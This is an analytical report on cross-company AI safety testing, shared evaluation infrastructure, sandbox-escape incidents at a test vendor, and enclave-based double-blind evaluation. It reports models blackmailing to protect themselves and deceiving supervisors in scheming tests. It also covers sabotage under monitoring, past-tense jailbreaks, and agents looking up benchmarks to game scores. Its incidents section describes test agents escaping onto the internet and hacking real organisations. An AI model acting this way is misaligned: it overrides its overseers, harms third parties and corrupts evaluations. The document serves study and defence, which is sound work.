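Every model occasionally leaked information to expose wrongdoing, and Claude Opus 4 did so slightly more often than the rest. The scenarios strongly encouraged this. In one, GPT-4.1 controlled a city's water supply during a drought and found that luxury hotels were getting more than 200 times as much water per person as the slums. It emailed journalists, but only after the auditor had planted a file of press contacts.

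Anthropic also used an older set of scenarios in which a model can blackmail someone to protect itself or its goals. It had to modify them for the reasoning models, and in the modified version o3 blackmailed in 9% of samples and o4-mini in 1%. These figures can't be compared with those for the other models, which faced the original version. Bowman and colleagues prefer to treat the scenarios as proof that all the models will sometimes behave this way, rather than as a ranking.

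### What OpenAI found

OpenAI began with the *instruction hierarchy*, the rule that a model should put its built-in policies first, the developer's instructions second and the user's requests last. In one test, the instructions contained a password and the user tried to trick the model into revealing it. Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and o3 all got perfect scores. When the user's requests conflicted with the developer's instructions over several turns, the Claude models did slightly better than o3.

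The Claude models did less well on jailbreaks. OpenAI took 60 forbidden questions and disguised each in roughly 20 ways, and its automatic grader scored the Claude models slightly below o3 and o4-mini. But when staff read a large selection of the failures, they decided most of the gap came from the grader. In one case, a landlord wanted a polite way to keep out families with babies, old people and disabled people. The grader passed Claude Sonnet 4, which refused, but failed Claude Opus 4, which ignored the prejudice and listed lawful criteria such as income and rental history. The Claude models' one real weakness was that they sometimes answered a harmful question if the user put it in the past tense, as if asking about history.

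To test for hallucination, OpenAI asked the models about real people and obscure facts without letting them search the web. The Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time. On the questions about people, o3 gave more than twice as many fully correct answers as the Claude models, but it also made up more. On short factual questions, o3 and the two Claude models had about the same ratio of right to wrong answers. At the same ratio, a model that answers more questions gets more right and more wrong.

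OpenAI takes the refusals as a sign that the Claude models can detect their own uncertainty. The equal ratios are some reason to doubt this, because a model that refused mainly the questions it would have got wrong should have a better ratio on the rest, unless it had less knowledge than o3 to begin with.

The scheming tests put an agent in situations where it can gain by deceiving someone. For example, it can get a powerful tool only by promising a supervisor not to use it, and then finds that the tool would produce a much better result. OpenAI designed 13 such environments with Apollo Research and ran each task 100 times. Average scheming rates were below 25% for every model, according to Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?* The models that schemed least were o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, and o4-mini and Claude Opus 4 with reasoning on were among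 those that schemed most. With only 13 environments, a model that always schemes in one and never in the others would average almost 8%, so OpenAI also counted the environments in which each model schemed rarely or never.

### Why the results can't be merged

Both reports cover the same six models, but neither company wants readers to combine the results into one table. OpenAI says it wasn't aiming for "apples-to-apples" comparisons, and Bowman and colleagues say they gave little priority to precise ones. Some coverage still confused the two evaluations. VentureBeat, for example, reported that both companies had used SHADE-Arena, a test of whether an agent can carry out a harmful side task without a monitor noticing, when only Anthropic had used it.

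Even the Claude models were set up differently in the two reports, because Anthropic turned their reasoning off in its main test and OpenAI usually left it on. OpenAI's results suggest that the setting matters. Claude Opus 4 schemed more with reasoning on, and Claude Sonnet 4 without reasoning easily beat Claude Opus 4 with reasoning in a test where the model has to tutor a student without giving away the answer.

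The way each company built its tests also affected the comparison. OpenAI's staff found many of their attacks by trying them on OpenAI's models and keeping the ones that worked. Suppose two models each give in to 10% of attacks, but their weaknesses are unrelated. Testers try 1,000 attacks on the first model, keep the 100 that succeed, and replay those on both. The first model may fail nearly all 100, while the second fails about 10. The models are equally robust, but the one from the company that wrote the test looks much worse. OpenAI acknowledges that this could explain some of Claude's lead when instructions conflicted. The scheming environments have a similar problem because OpenAI developed almost all of them against its own smaller reasoning models, although the two companies' models performed about equally there. Anthropic also designed its blackmail scenarios around known problems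 with its own model, Claude.

A harness built for one company's models can put another company's models at a disadvantage. Anthropic ran its main test of OpenAI's models on text-only software that it had optimised for Claude, instead of the tool system built into OpenAI's API. As a result, GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with tools in about 6% of all conversations, often by announcing that they would use a tool and then stopping. Bowman and colleagues don't think this affected the findings on misuse or sycophancy much, but it made the tests of deception and self-preservation harder to interpret. For SHADE-Arena, they used OpenAI's tool system, but their software couldn't carry a model's hidden reasoning from one turn to the next. Claude was much better at subtle sabotage, but most of the difference may reflect how well each model could work under those conditions.

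OpenAI's models accept a special "developer message" that the Claude models do not, so OpenAI left the message out of the main tutoring comparison. With it included, o3 scored above 0.98 and GPT-4.1 above 0.75. Leaving it out made the conditions more alike but tested OpenAI's models without a protection that customers can use.

Grading is another weak point. Anthropic hid the models' names from the judge, Claude, but it may still recognise and prefer Claude's style of answer. OpenAI found its own grader's errors only because people read the transcripts, and those errors affected Anthropic's models most. A company that wanted to embarrass its competitor could have published only the automatic scores.

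### A competitor as auditor

A rival lab has the skills to test another developer's model. Its staff build similar models, have seen similar failures, and have tests that nobody else has. It also has a reason to look hard, because any fault it finds is in a competing product.

The reports the companies published in 2025 were noticeably polite. Anthropic praised o3, and OpenAI explained away much of Claude's apparent weakness on jailbreaks. The companies may simply have been honest, but they had also exchanged results beforehand, so each knew what the other was about to publish. Bowman and colleagues say Anthropic did this to avoid major misunderstandings, which is sensible, since a rival will quickly spot an error in how someone has run its model. It also gives both sides a chance to soften their findings in the hope that the other will do the same. A single exchange isn't enough to tell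 whether the politeness came from honesty or from softening. If each company had deposited its report with a third party before seeing the other's, readers would have more reason to trust the compliments.

Both reports also serve as advertising. OpenAI repeatedly mentions GPT-5's improvement on the problems Anthropic found, and Anthropic mentions its progress with Claude Opus 4.1. Neither newer model was part of the exchange.

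Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to its tools earlier in the month the reports came out, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*. Anthropic accused OpenAI of breaking its terms by letting programmers use Claude while building new GPT models. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that both companies said this had nothing to do with the tests. Even so, the episode shows that a rival's access is fragile, because the company under test can withdraw it over a commercial dispute.

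Testing a model also produces thousands of its answers, which a competitor could use to train its own model. AI companies worry about this a good deal. In April 2026, Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies were sharing information about Chinese rivals that copy their models in this way, through an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum. Those companies face the same outside threat, whereas in mutual testing each company may lose if the other tests its model well.

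### Competition law

American antitrust law is strict about competitors who agree to fix prices or limit output, and it judges most other agreements by their effects. Running safety tests on a rival's released model doesn't limit anyone's output. Sharing an unreleased model is riskier, since a competitor could learn what will be released and when, and companies that know each other's plans may compete less.

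In March 2026, an article in Lawfare argued that fear of the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission discourages AI companies from working together on safety. The International Center for Law & Economics, a think tank, repeated the point in a comment to the two agencies. The comment noted that the 2025 exchange covered only released models and suggested that antitrust concerns may hinder testing of unreleased ones, but it relies on the Lawfare article for this and adds no independent evidence. Bowman and colleagues instead say they chose models based on how widely people used them and whether Anthropic's software could run them. Commercial secrecy would explain the exclusion of unreleased models just as well.

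Doubt about antitrust law can do harm even without a lawsuit. According to Just Security, antitrust questions depend so heavily on the facts that in-house lawyers can't simply let researchers contact their counterparts at other companies. Each case needs a slow review, and busy researchers may decide not to ask. Smaller companies have fewer lawyers and may find this even harder. *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) also reports concern inside the labs and quotes Anthropic's request for official guidance on which kinds of safety cooperation are allowed.

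Such guidance would be easier to write for testing than for a coordinated halt to AI development, which some people in the industry now want. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) warns that antitrust law might prevent such a halt. A pause is an agreement among competitors to hold back their products, whereas a testing agreement leaves each company free to release what it likes. A testing agreement would be much closer to a pause if it let one company delay another's release because of a bad result.

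### No second exchange by September 2026

By the end of September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had not published a repeat of the exercise, and no other pair of leading developers had published a similar one. OpenAI and Anthropic did discuss another round, and on 21 September The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported on a proposed agreement. According to Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other’s AI models*, the agreement would have been legally binding, given each company API access to the other's commercial models, and barred both from keeping the other's data.

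Accounts agree that OpenAI and Anthropic had not completed a deal, but differ on whether they were still negotiating. Mint described the negotiations as current, as did Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*. Two days after Rai's article, Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, wrote that the deal had reached the contract stage and then fallen through. Ehsan's version fits better with The Information's report, which refers to the "recent past" and to companies that "neared" a deal.

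The ban on keeping data would protect against copying but could weaken the audit. OpenAI found its grader's mistakes by rereading the transcripts. If testers had to delete these, nobody could recheck a disputed result. The companies could avoid this problem by leaving the transcripts with a third party. The deal would also have covered only commercial models, so it would have missed the unreleased systems that Brundage and colleagues worry about most.

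Companies can also test rivals' models without an agreement. In 2026 Anthropic ran simulations on models from six developers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, to look for models that obey harmful instructions and agents that pursue their own aims. A company that tests alone doesn't have to please a partner. But it can't count on the other developer to relax its filters or point out mistakes before publication, and readers have more reason to distrust a company that evaluates competitors who didn't ask to be tested.

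In 2025, Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic expected close coordination to remain a small part of the company's safety testing because it takes so much organising, and thought that publishing the tests would reach more people. OpenAI found the exchange fairly straightforward to run, though it wanted more standard software. In September 2026, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). This is a smaller commitment than letting a competitor publish an assessment of OpenAI's models.

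### One report, signed by all

Under a more modest proposal, developers would agree on how to run public benchmarks, then publish the scores of their current and older models in one report that they all sign. This is meant as a stopgap until independent organisations can do the testing.

Scores that developers report for their own models can be hard to compare, even on the same benchmark. SWE-bench Verified, for instance, consists of 500 software problems. Anthropic ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 of them and later models on all 500, while OpenAI used a subset of 477 from o3-mini onwards. A model that solves 80% of the 477 could score anywhere from about 76% to 81% on the full set, depending on the 23 missing problems, which is enough to change the order of two close competitors. Anthropic also changed the tools, the use of reasoning and the number of attempts between releases.

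An agreed method would remove these differences with little effort, and the companies wouldn't have to give each other special access. But they have little reason to adopt one. Each can now pick the setup that makes its newest model score best, and few customers read the footnotes. Supporters hope that once one company accepts common rules, the others will look evasive if they refuse. That might persuade a company with middling scores, but the leader has more to lose from a fair comparison.

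A company can also sign a report without checking the results. If all the companies still test their own models, each can repeat a test until it likes the score, and its rivals will be vouching for numbers they didn't see produced. To check the results, the companies would need at least to share their full logs or rerun a random sample of each other's tests.

The companies would also be choosing the tests for their own models. If every member has a veto, the group will tend to drop any benchmark that makes one of them look bad. A standard written by the largest developers could also put smaller ones at a disadvantage, which brings back the antitrust problem. A common harness may handicap models trained to use different tools, as Anthropic's did in 2025. The usual solution is to publish two scores, one from the common setup and one from the company's own, though companies will probably quote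 the higher score in their marketing.

Finally, comparable scores can still come from a flawed test. OpenAI itself eventually concluded that SWE-bench Verified no longer meaningfully measured programming ability. A signed report would have given every developer's score on that same test. Readers would also have learned little from it about sycophancy, blackmail or scheming, where the tests are newer and developers agree much less on what a good score would look like.

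## The parts of shared evaluation infrastructure and who controls them

Evaluators share benchmarks, and a flawed benchmark misleads everyone who uses it. They also share the software that runs the tests, the computers that contain the agents, the format of the results and, in some cases, a supplier that provides all of these. Sharing saves a lot of work, but it gives the owner of each part some control over what its users can find out.

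| Layer | What it does | Example | Who can change or withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task set | Supplies the tasks and defines success | AgentHarm, a public set of harmful requests | Its authors, though anyone can keep a copy |
| Harness | Runs the model on each task | Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute | The institute, though anyone can keep a copy |
| Isolated environment | Gives the agent tools and keeps it away from real systems | A sealed-off part of a server | Whoever runs the test |
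| Logs and results | Record what happened in a form others can read | Every Eval Ever, from the EvalEval Coalition | The format's maintainers |
| Transcript analysis | Searches the logs for errors and odd behaviour | Docent, from the nonprofit Transluce | Transluce |
| Compute | Supplies the processors | Free credits from a cloud company | The cloud company |
| Model access | Lets the tester run the model | A developer's API | The developer |
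| Maintenance | Fixes errors and warns users | The team behind a benchmark | Whoever pays that team |

### One task from definition to score

Seven public benchmarks supplied nearly all the tasks in the 2025 joint test on fraud and leaks. One of them, ToolEmu, gives agents incomplete instructions. A hypothetical task of this kind might ask the agent to email a bank statement to Sarah when the address book contains two Sarahs. The agent would pass if it asked which one the user meant.

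In Inspect, an evaluator would split this task into a *dataset* item with the instruction and any files, a *solver* that controls how the agent works on it, and a *scorer* that marks the result. Because these are separate, another team can change the solver, for instance to give the agent different tools, without changing what counts as a pass.

The agent also needs tools, such as an email program. In ToolEmu, a language model simulates each tool and generates a plausible reply. This saves programming, but the replies vary from run to run, so the participants in the joint test wrote fixed tools by hand, as UK AISI explains. They also turned questions from chatbot benchmarks into instructions, changing "how can I do this" to "do this for me". These changes were sensible, but an adapted task is a new task, so its scores don't belong in the same table as published scores for the original.

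After the test material was translated into eight more languages, Singapore ran the main tests on Moonshot, its own platform. The email tool imitated an email program but sent nothing, which made the test safe but less realistic. When an agent needs a whole computer, Inspect can start a *container*, a separate area of a server with its own files and programs. A container may still have internet access, so the tester has to block or filter the connection and check that this works.

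Human annotators and two judge models then graded the transcript of each run. The transcript included the request, the agent's reasoning and tool calls, the tools' replies and the final answer. The pass rate was the share of all tasks that the humans marked as a pass. That total included runs they marked "not applicable", for example because a technical failure made it impossible to tell whether the agent would have behaved safely. With 70 passes, 70 failures and 16 such runs, the pass rate would be 70/156, or 45%, compared with 50% if the 16 were excluded. The published rate of disagreement between judges and humans excludes these runs, so the two rates have different denominators.

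Even the number of tasks needs a record. The counts that UK AISI gives for each source add up to 158, two more than the 156 that the institutes reported running. Two tasks may have been dropped during preparation, and a record would let readers check.

### Reading and comparing the results

A test like this produces thousands of pages of transcripts. Inspect saves each run in a log file and comes with a viewer, so a second team can look through the agent's steps without rerunning the test. Docent uses language models to search and summarise large collections of transcripts. A researcher could use it to find every run in which the agent reported a missing file, and so quickly identify the broken hacking puzzles from the 2025 test. Its answers also need checking, because the models it uses can miss or misread things, as a judge model can.

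Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard combines several of the layers. It runs agents through one harness on many cloud machines at once, ranks them by cost as well as accuracy, and shares the logs. In 2025 the Princeton team reported 21,730 runs across nine models and nine benchmarks for about $40,000, or just under $2 a run. Using language models to search the logs, the researchers found that some agents had looked for the benchmark online instead of solving the task, which the accuracy scores alone would not have shown.

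Results from different harnesses are still hard to compare because each harness saves different details under different names. The EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers who study evaluation, designed a common format called Every Eval Ever. A results file in this format identifies the model, the source of the score and the settings used to get that score. Converting results to this format can't recover details that nobody saved, such as a token limit.

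### The main design choices

**Central or distributed execution.** If one institute runs every test, the settings stay the same and only one team pays for the computers, but the other institutes have to work from transcripts of tests they didn't run and can't easily repeat. Running every test twice, as Singapore and Korea did in 2026, solves this but costs roughly twice as much.

Partial reruns cost less than full ones but can miss faults. Suppose 8 of 156 tasks contain a fault that would show up on different software. A second team that reruns 16 randomly chosen tasks has about a 59% chance of including at least one faulty task, and a team that reruns 40 has about a 91% chance. A fault that affects every task, such as a wrong setting for the answer extractor, should show up in almost any sample.

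**Open or held-out tasks.** Anyone can inspect an open task set and report mistakes, but developers can also train on it, even by accident. A held-out set avoids this by putting one organisation in charge of the tasks, but far fewer people can then spot a wrong answer. In July 2026, for example, the American standards agency NIST launched a testbed program that evaluates models on sequestered data, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. Secure enclaves may eventually let outsiders run checks on hidden tasks without reading them.

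**Versioning.** Every change to a task, tool or answer key should produce a new version number, and every score should include that number. If maintainers correct 10 answers in a set of 200, a model's score can move by up to 5 percentage points without any change in the model. A leaderboard that mixes versions may therefore rank two closely matched models by when they were tested.

**Correction.** Fixing a faulty item is usually easy, but reaching everyone who has already published a score with it is harder, particularly for a public benchmark that people download without giving their names. A maintainer can at least publish a list of known faults and keep the old version available, so users can work out how much their scores would change. If the original logs were kept, correcting an answer key only requires rescoring them, while correcting a broken tool requires running the model again.

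**Funding.** A test needs maintenance for as long as people use it, but the funding often runs out sooner. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined twelve African evaluation projects, all of which relied on time-limited resources. The team behind one benchmark, IrokoBench, had to combine support from five short-term sources. None of the access programmes the projects used offers long-term support that renews automatically.

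Small sums can be enough for some studies, though. The Ugandan organisation Sunbird AI needed only about 20 hours of processor time for a speech recognition study, which it paid for with a foundation grant. For work of that size, the scarce resource is probably staff who can keep a test running after the first paper appears.

### Designing a test without running it

Adan and colleagues divide power over an evaluation into two kinds. *Design authority* is control over what evaluators test and how, including the harms, tasks, metrics and scoring. *Infrastructure authority* is control over the computers, data, funding and model access that the test depends on, and over the terms of their use. An evaluator can have one without the other. For instance, African researchers designed Uhura, a benchmark in six African languages, but ran it through commercial APIs with free credits from OpenAI. They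 published on their own terms, but the API providers could have ended their access at any time.

In the African projects, design authority alone never gave researchers more than partial independence. Adan and colleagues count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence, so they acknowledge that this link is partly built into their definitions. They also acknowledge that twelve cases can't support a statistical conclusion.

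The second half of the study is more relevant to joint audits. Adan and colleagues used published reports to record the role of each of the Network's ten members in its three joint exercises of 2024 and 2025. The United States sat out the third, which leaves 29 records, one for each institute in each exercise. Seven of these contain no role because the report on the 2024 pilot named only its three leads. In the other 22, they found that lead institutes ran models in all eight of their records, while institutes that didn't lead ran models in five of 14.

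To some extent this is what anyone would expect, because an institute with a working platform is the natural choice to lead. The differences among the other members are more interesting:

| Institute | Contribution to the 2025 exercises | Ran models? |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | Added metrics, annotated, analysed cybersecurity results | Yes, in both |
| EU AI Office | Analysed cybersecurity results | Yes, in the agent exercise |
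| Canada | Translated, annotated and analysed Cantonese and Farsi | No record of it |
| Kenya | Annotated and analysed Kiswahili, then wrote ten new fraud tasks with their tools | No record of it |

Kenya's role in design grew between the two exercises. Kenya and France were the only non-lead members to contribute new tasks, and Kenya's covered fraud, phishing and impersonation. But Singapore ran Kenya's tasks on its own platform and scored them with its own instruments. France, Korea and Australia also contributed substantially to the design of the agent exercise without leading it, and all three ran models.

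Canada is rich, but its position was close to Kenya's, so national income can't be the whole explanation. Adan and colleagues caution that documents cannot show whether an institute chose its role or had no alternative. Canada and Kenya may both have preferred to specialise in languages. Reports may also describe the leads' work more fully than other institutes' work, so a missing record doesn't prove that an institute never ran a model. The researchers plan to conduct interviews, which would help.

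Adan and colleagues also point out that in the agent exercise the judge models were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, whose speakers had little say over the instruments. India isn't a member of the Network, and Kenya didn't set the scoring. They are wise not to claim that this caused the errors, because in the previous exercise the judge disagreed with humans most often in Japanese, at 18.9%, and Japan's institute helped lead that exercise.

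Their recommendations turn the diagnosis into conditions that an outsider can check against a published report:

| Recommendation | Kenya in the agent exercise, as judged by Adan and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Each participant leads at least one harm category or group of tasks, including its scoring | Partly met |
| Each participant gets model access and compute directly | Not met |
| Written, multi-year terms of access | Not demonstrated in public records |
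| Tasks that reflect local risks, and judge models checked in each language | Partly met |
| The right to publish separately and to keep using the tasks and tools | Partly met |

The last condition is the cheapest because the lead institute only has to hand over a finished test. Direct compute for ten members would cost more and might be wasted on institutes that prefer to contribute translations. It would be reasonable to offer compute to all ten without requiring them to use it.

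Korea's record suggests that a member's position can change quickly. In the first 2025 exercise, Korea translated and annotated, and in the second it ran its own variations. By the 2026 test with Singapore, which the study doesn't cover, it was an equal partner.

The same two kinds of authority apply when a company admits an outside evaluator. Under the agreement described in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce has a good deal of say over the analysis because it can use some of its own tools and evaluations on certain models. It has very little say over the machines the analysis runs on, since OpenAI pays for the compute, provides the devices and decides whether to grant requests for more access.

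### How one fault reaches every user

Suppose 10 of the 200 answers in a shared key are wrong. A model that solves every task correctly will score 95% at every laboratory that uses the key, and the matching results will look like confirmation that the score is right. A model that scores above 95% has matched some of the wrong answers, perhaps because it saw the key during training.

A biased judge model has a similar effect, and adding more teams does little to reduce it. Suppose four teams measure the same pass rate. Each team's own choices add a typical error of 3 points, and their shared judge adds an unrelated error of 4 points. One team's total error is √(3² + 4²), or 5 points. Averaging the four results shrinks only the part that differs between teams, so the error is still √(3²/4 + 4²), or about 4.3 points. With four separate judges that were equally inaccurate but in unrelated ways,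 the error of the average would be only about 2.5 points.

In practice, separate judges often make similar mistakes. Both judges in the 2025 test tended to be too lenient, so a second judge would have helped less than this calculation implies. Having people grade a random sample is a better check on a bias that several models share.

Bad answers and lenient judges produce wrong numbers. A badly isolated environment can also harm people who have nothing to do with the test.

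### The Irregular incidents

Irregular, a Tel Aviv company founded in 2023, builds and runs cybersecurity tests for AI developers. During the spring and summer of 2026, models from four of its customers reached the open internet in the course of its tests and broke into the systems of outside organisations. The companies announced this separately:

| Company | Announced | How it learned of the problem | What it reported |
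|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 30 July | From its own review of old test runs | Breaches of three organisations in six runs |
| OpenAI | 4 August | From Irregular, on 29 July | A breach of one website |
| Meta | 5 August | From Irregular | A breach of one outside service |
| Google | 18 September | Not stated | Breaches of three companies' systems in May |

According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), its instructions stated that the model was in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online. In one scenario, the fictional target shared its name with a real website. When models couldn't reach the simulated target, some went after the real website. OpenAI (2026) describes the same basic cause.

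Meta and Anthropic differ over who was responsible. A Meta spokesperson blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular", Griffin and Metz reported in *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing*. Anthropic attributed the open connection to a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular. It said that both could have checked the internet connection beforehand and reviewed the logs more thoroughly, and that it would approach the fixes as if it alone were responsible. Anthropic's account is more convincing because the company wrote the instructions about internet access and had the transcripts of its own runs.

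Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* confirms the name clash and the unintended internet access, and attributes the choice of name to "human oversight". It traces the issue to "a single evaluation scenario", but Anthropic says its three incidents each involved a different scenario. Irregular may have meant only the name clash, the case it describes in detail. Irregular hasn't given a total number of incidents, so outsiders can't reconcile the two accounts.

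Irregular says break-ins happen in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. Anthropic's figures are compatible with this. It found six cases in 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500, though its review wasn't limited to Irregular's tests. But Irregular says it typically runs at least thousands of simulations before a model's release. At a rate of 1 in 20,000, a supplier that runs 100,000 simulations should expect about five break-ins.

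Irregular's post drew heavy criticism. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* that "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader". He pointed out that the post gives no dates, doesn't name the people responsible for the fixes, and includes no criteria for checking them. He also noted that incidents with a single cause are still separate incidents. The article unfairly reports that Irregular didn't say whether it had notified the affected third parties, but Irregular's post states that it made sure they were notified.

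Google was the last company to comment, after The Wall Street Journal reported its case. It told the newspaper that it hadn't considered public disclosure necessary because the affected companies weren't harmed, according to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*. Irregular then confirmed that all four companies' cases were part of the same issue and that it had informed the developers in late July, according to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*.

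*One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the whole series of incidents to a supplier's badly configured test environment, rather than to four laboratories independently losing control of their models. Constantin is right about the open connection, but it doesn't explain everything the models did once they were online. Anthropic's oldest model continued its attack after recognising that the target was real, while its newest one stopped. Google says Gemini stopped in all three of its cases.

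Replacing Irregular wouldn't remove the risk either. In a separate incident in late July, models from OpenAI and another developer went beyond the limits of a cybersecurity test run by the UK AI Security Institute. The institute had deliberately given the agents internet access so they could download tools as a real attacker would, but hadn't told them clearly how they were allowed to use it. It counted 19 events, two involving an OpenAI model. According to OpenAI, the institute noticed the activity three days after the test began and contained it within about an hour. Anthropic's earliest incidents in Irregular's environment dated from April, and nobody noticed them until late July.

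In October 2026, American agencies published voluntary advice on such incidents in NIST's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. "Super intelligence" is now the federal government's official term for AI. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* lists several of the recommended controls, including computers that testers discard after one use and network filters that let an agent reach only approved addresses through a monitored gateway. Testers should also expect agents to find any mistake in the setup.

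A working address filter would have stopped the attack on the real website, regardless of the name chosen. Irregular's plan to keep checking invented names against real ones is worth carrying out, but it addresses only one way an agent can reach the wrong target. Irregular argues, with some justification, that certain tests need internet access to be realistic, but a filter can still allow the specific sites those tests require.

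### What sharing saves

But shared infrastructure also saves the institutes a lot of work. Of the 158 tasks that UK AISI lists by source for the agent exercise, 148 came from public benchmarks, so the institutes had to invent only ten. Few of the smaller institutes could build a harness, a log viewer and a secure test environment on their own. If they tried, some would probably make the same mistakes as Irregular, with fewer people watching.

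Sharing infrastructure also helps fixes spread. Anthropic told Irregular about the breaches on 27 July, and Irregular notified OpenAI two days later. If each company had made the same error in a private environment, Anthropic would have fixed only its own environment after the discovery, and the others would have had to learn about the risk from the news. The public did not hear about Google's case until 18 September. Other testers with similar environments could have used the information sooner, so a contract with a shared supplier should probably require it to promptly notify others besides its own customers.

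Most of the savings come from sharing tasks, harnesses and file formats, which anyone can inspect and correct if they are open. The case for sharing a judge model is weaker, since people rarely look for its mistakes when the scores seem plausible. Containment is the layer that most needs an independent check. A customer using a supplier's environment can still try to reach an outside address from inside it before the first run. This takes a few minutes and would probably have revealed the open connection in these tests before any model did.

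## Evaluating a model without revealing the model or the test

To test a model, someone has to put the model and the test items on the same computer. Developers are reluctant to send out their weights because they can cost tens of millions of dollars to produce and a thief could run them without safeguards. Evaluators are also reluctant to send out their test items, because a developer might train on them and items about weapons or hacking can themselves be dangerous.

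*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) calls this a *mutual privacy problem*. Each party has a private set P, which it wants to keep from the other, and a required set R, which it needs from the other. With M for the model owner and E for the evaluator, the problem is mutual if P_M ∩ R_E and P_E ∩ R_M are both non-empty. If the evaluator wants to study the weights, P_M and R_E overlap. The model owner doesn't strictly need to read the test items, but it may want to check that the evaluator is keeping to the agreed limits. The easiest way to check is to watch the evaluator's queries, which reveal the test.

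Contamination is common enough to worry about. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites one study that found strong evidence of leaked test data in about half of 31 models, and another that found the leaks inflate scores more in larger models. The scoring method can be worth hiding too. Volkswagen's cars contained software that recognised the American emissions test from signs such as the steering wheel's position and the car's speed. Bucknall and colleagues point out that an AI developer wouldn't need such software, because it usually knows when a test is taking place and controls the model throughout.

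Most outside evaluators send their test items through the developer's API and rely on a promise not to store them that they may be unable to verify. The makers of ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, therefore tested OpenAI's o3 only on a "semi-private" set and held back their fully private one. But secrecy can also limit what auditors find. After the group now called METR audited an Anthropic model, Anthropic concluded that it could have helped the auditors find more if it had known their method. Bucknall and colleagues would rather give evaluators more information about the model, even if they sometimes waste time rediscovering what the developer already knows.

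A neutral third party could hold both the model and the test. OpenMined's *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)* explains that this rarely works because organisations that understand a field well enough to handle its secrets usually have a stake in it. OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, wants to use a computer chip instead of a third party.

### A run inside a secure enclave

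A *secure enclave* is a hardware-protected area where code runs on data that the machine's operator can't read. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into the chip, and the chip derives a private key from them. The chip also uses a temporary key to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory, and destroys that key when the enclave stops.

To show what is running inside, the chip computes a *hash* of the software, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the code. It then signs the hash with the private key. Checking this signature from another computer is called *remote attestation*. Trask and colleagues illustrate its use with two millionaires who want to know which is richer without revealing their bank balances. They agree on a program that reads two numbers, reports which is larger and deletes everything. Each millionaire checks the attestation before sending a number.

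A model evaluation is harder because each side's code may also contain trade secrets. With PySyft, OpenMined's software, a run has seven steps:

1. The developer gathers its weights and the code that runs the model, and the evaluator gathers the test items and the scoring code.
2. One of them rents a computer with an enclave and starts it. That party can switch the enclave off but has no other special powers.
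3. Each party requests a signed hash of the enclave's software and compares it with the expected one. The request can include a fresh random number, so that nobody can pass off an old reply as a new one.
4. If the two sides' code has to fit together closely, each can upload a dummy model or a dummy test for the other to practise on.
5. Both upload their code and their secret material in encrypted form. They may black out parts of the code.
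6. Each party reads what it can see of the other's code and approves or rejects the run.
7. If both approve, the enclave runs the test and sends the result to whoever they agreed should receive it.

Blacked-out code might copy the test items and send them to the developer. PySyft limits this risk with an *allow-list* of functions, such as one that adds two arrays of numbers. The hidden parts of the code may call only these functions, none of which can send data out. The evaluator can then be confident that the code can't leak the test, even without knowing what it calculates.

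A hash is also useless unless the parties know which source code it belongs to. Ideally, anyone can rebuild the enclave's software from public source code and get the same hash. One honest person who gets a different hash can then expose a substitution.

Both parties still have to trust that the chip manufacturer and the cloud company won't collude against them. They also can't inspect the chip's lowest-level software, although every customer gets the same version, which makes it hard to target one victim. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) lists several published attacks on enclaves, including one that exploits patterns in the encrypted memory.

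### The Gemini pilot

Google DeepMind announced a pilot of this method on 27 August 2026. The pilot tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small model from 2025 that ran on a single graphics processor. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, describe it as the first such test of a proprietary, "frontier class" model, a generous label for a model of that size and age. Trask and colleagues expect the largest models to need clusters of enclaves, which they haven't yet tried.

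AVERI, an AI auditing research institute, tested Gemini with prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. The prompts covered subjects such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, and came from a reserve that no model had processed. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own prompts about content that is harmful in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator saw the weights, and Google DeepMind saw neither the prompts nor the responses.

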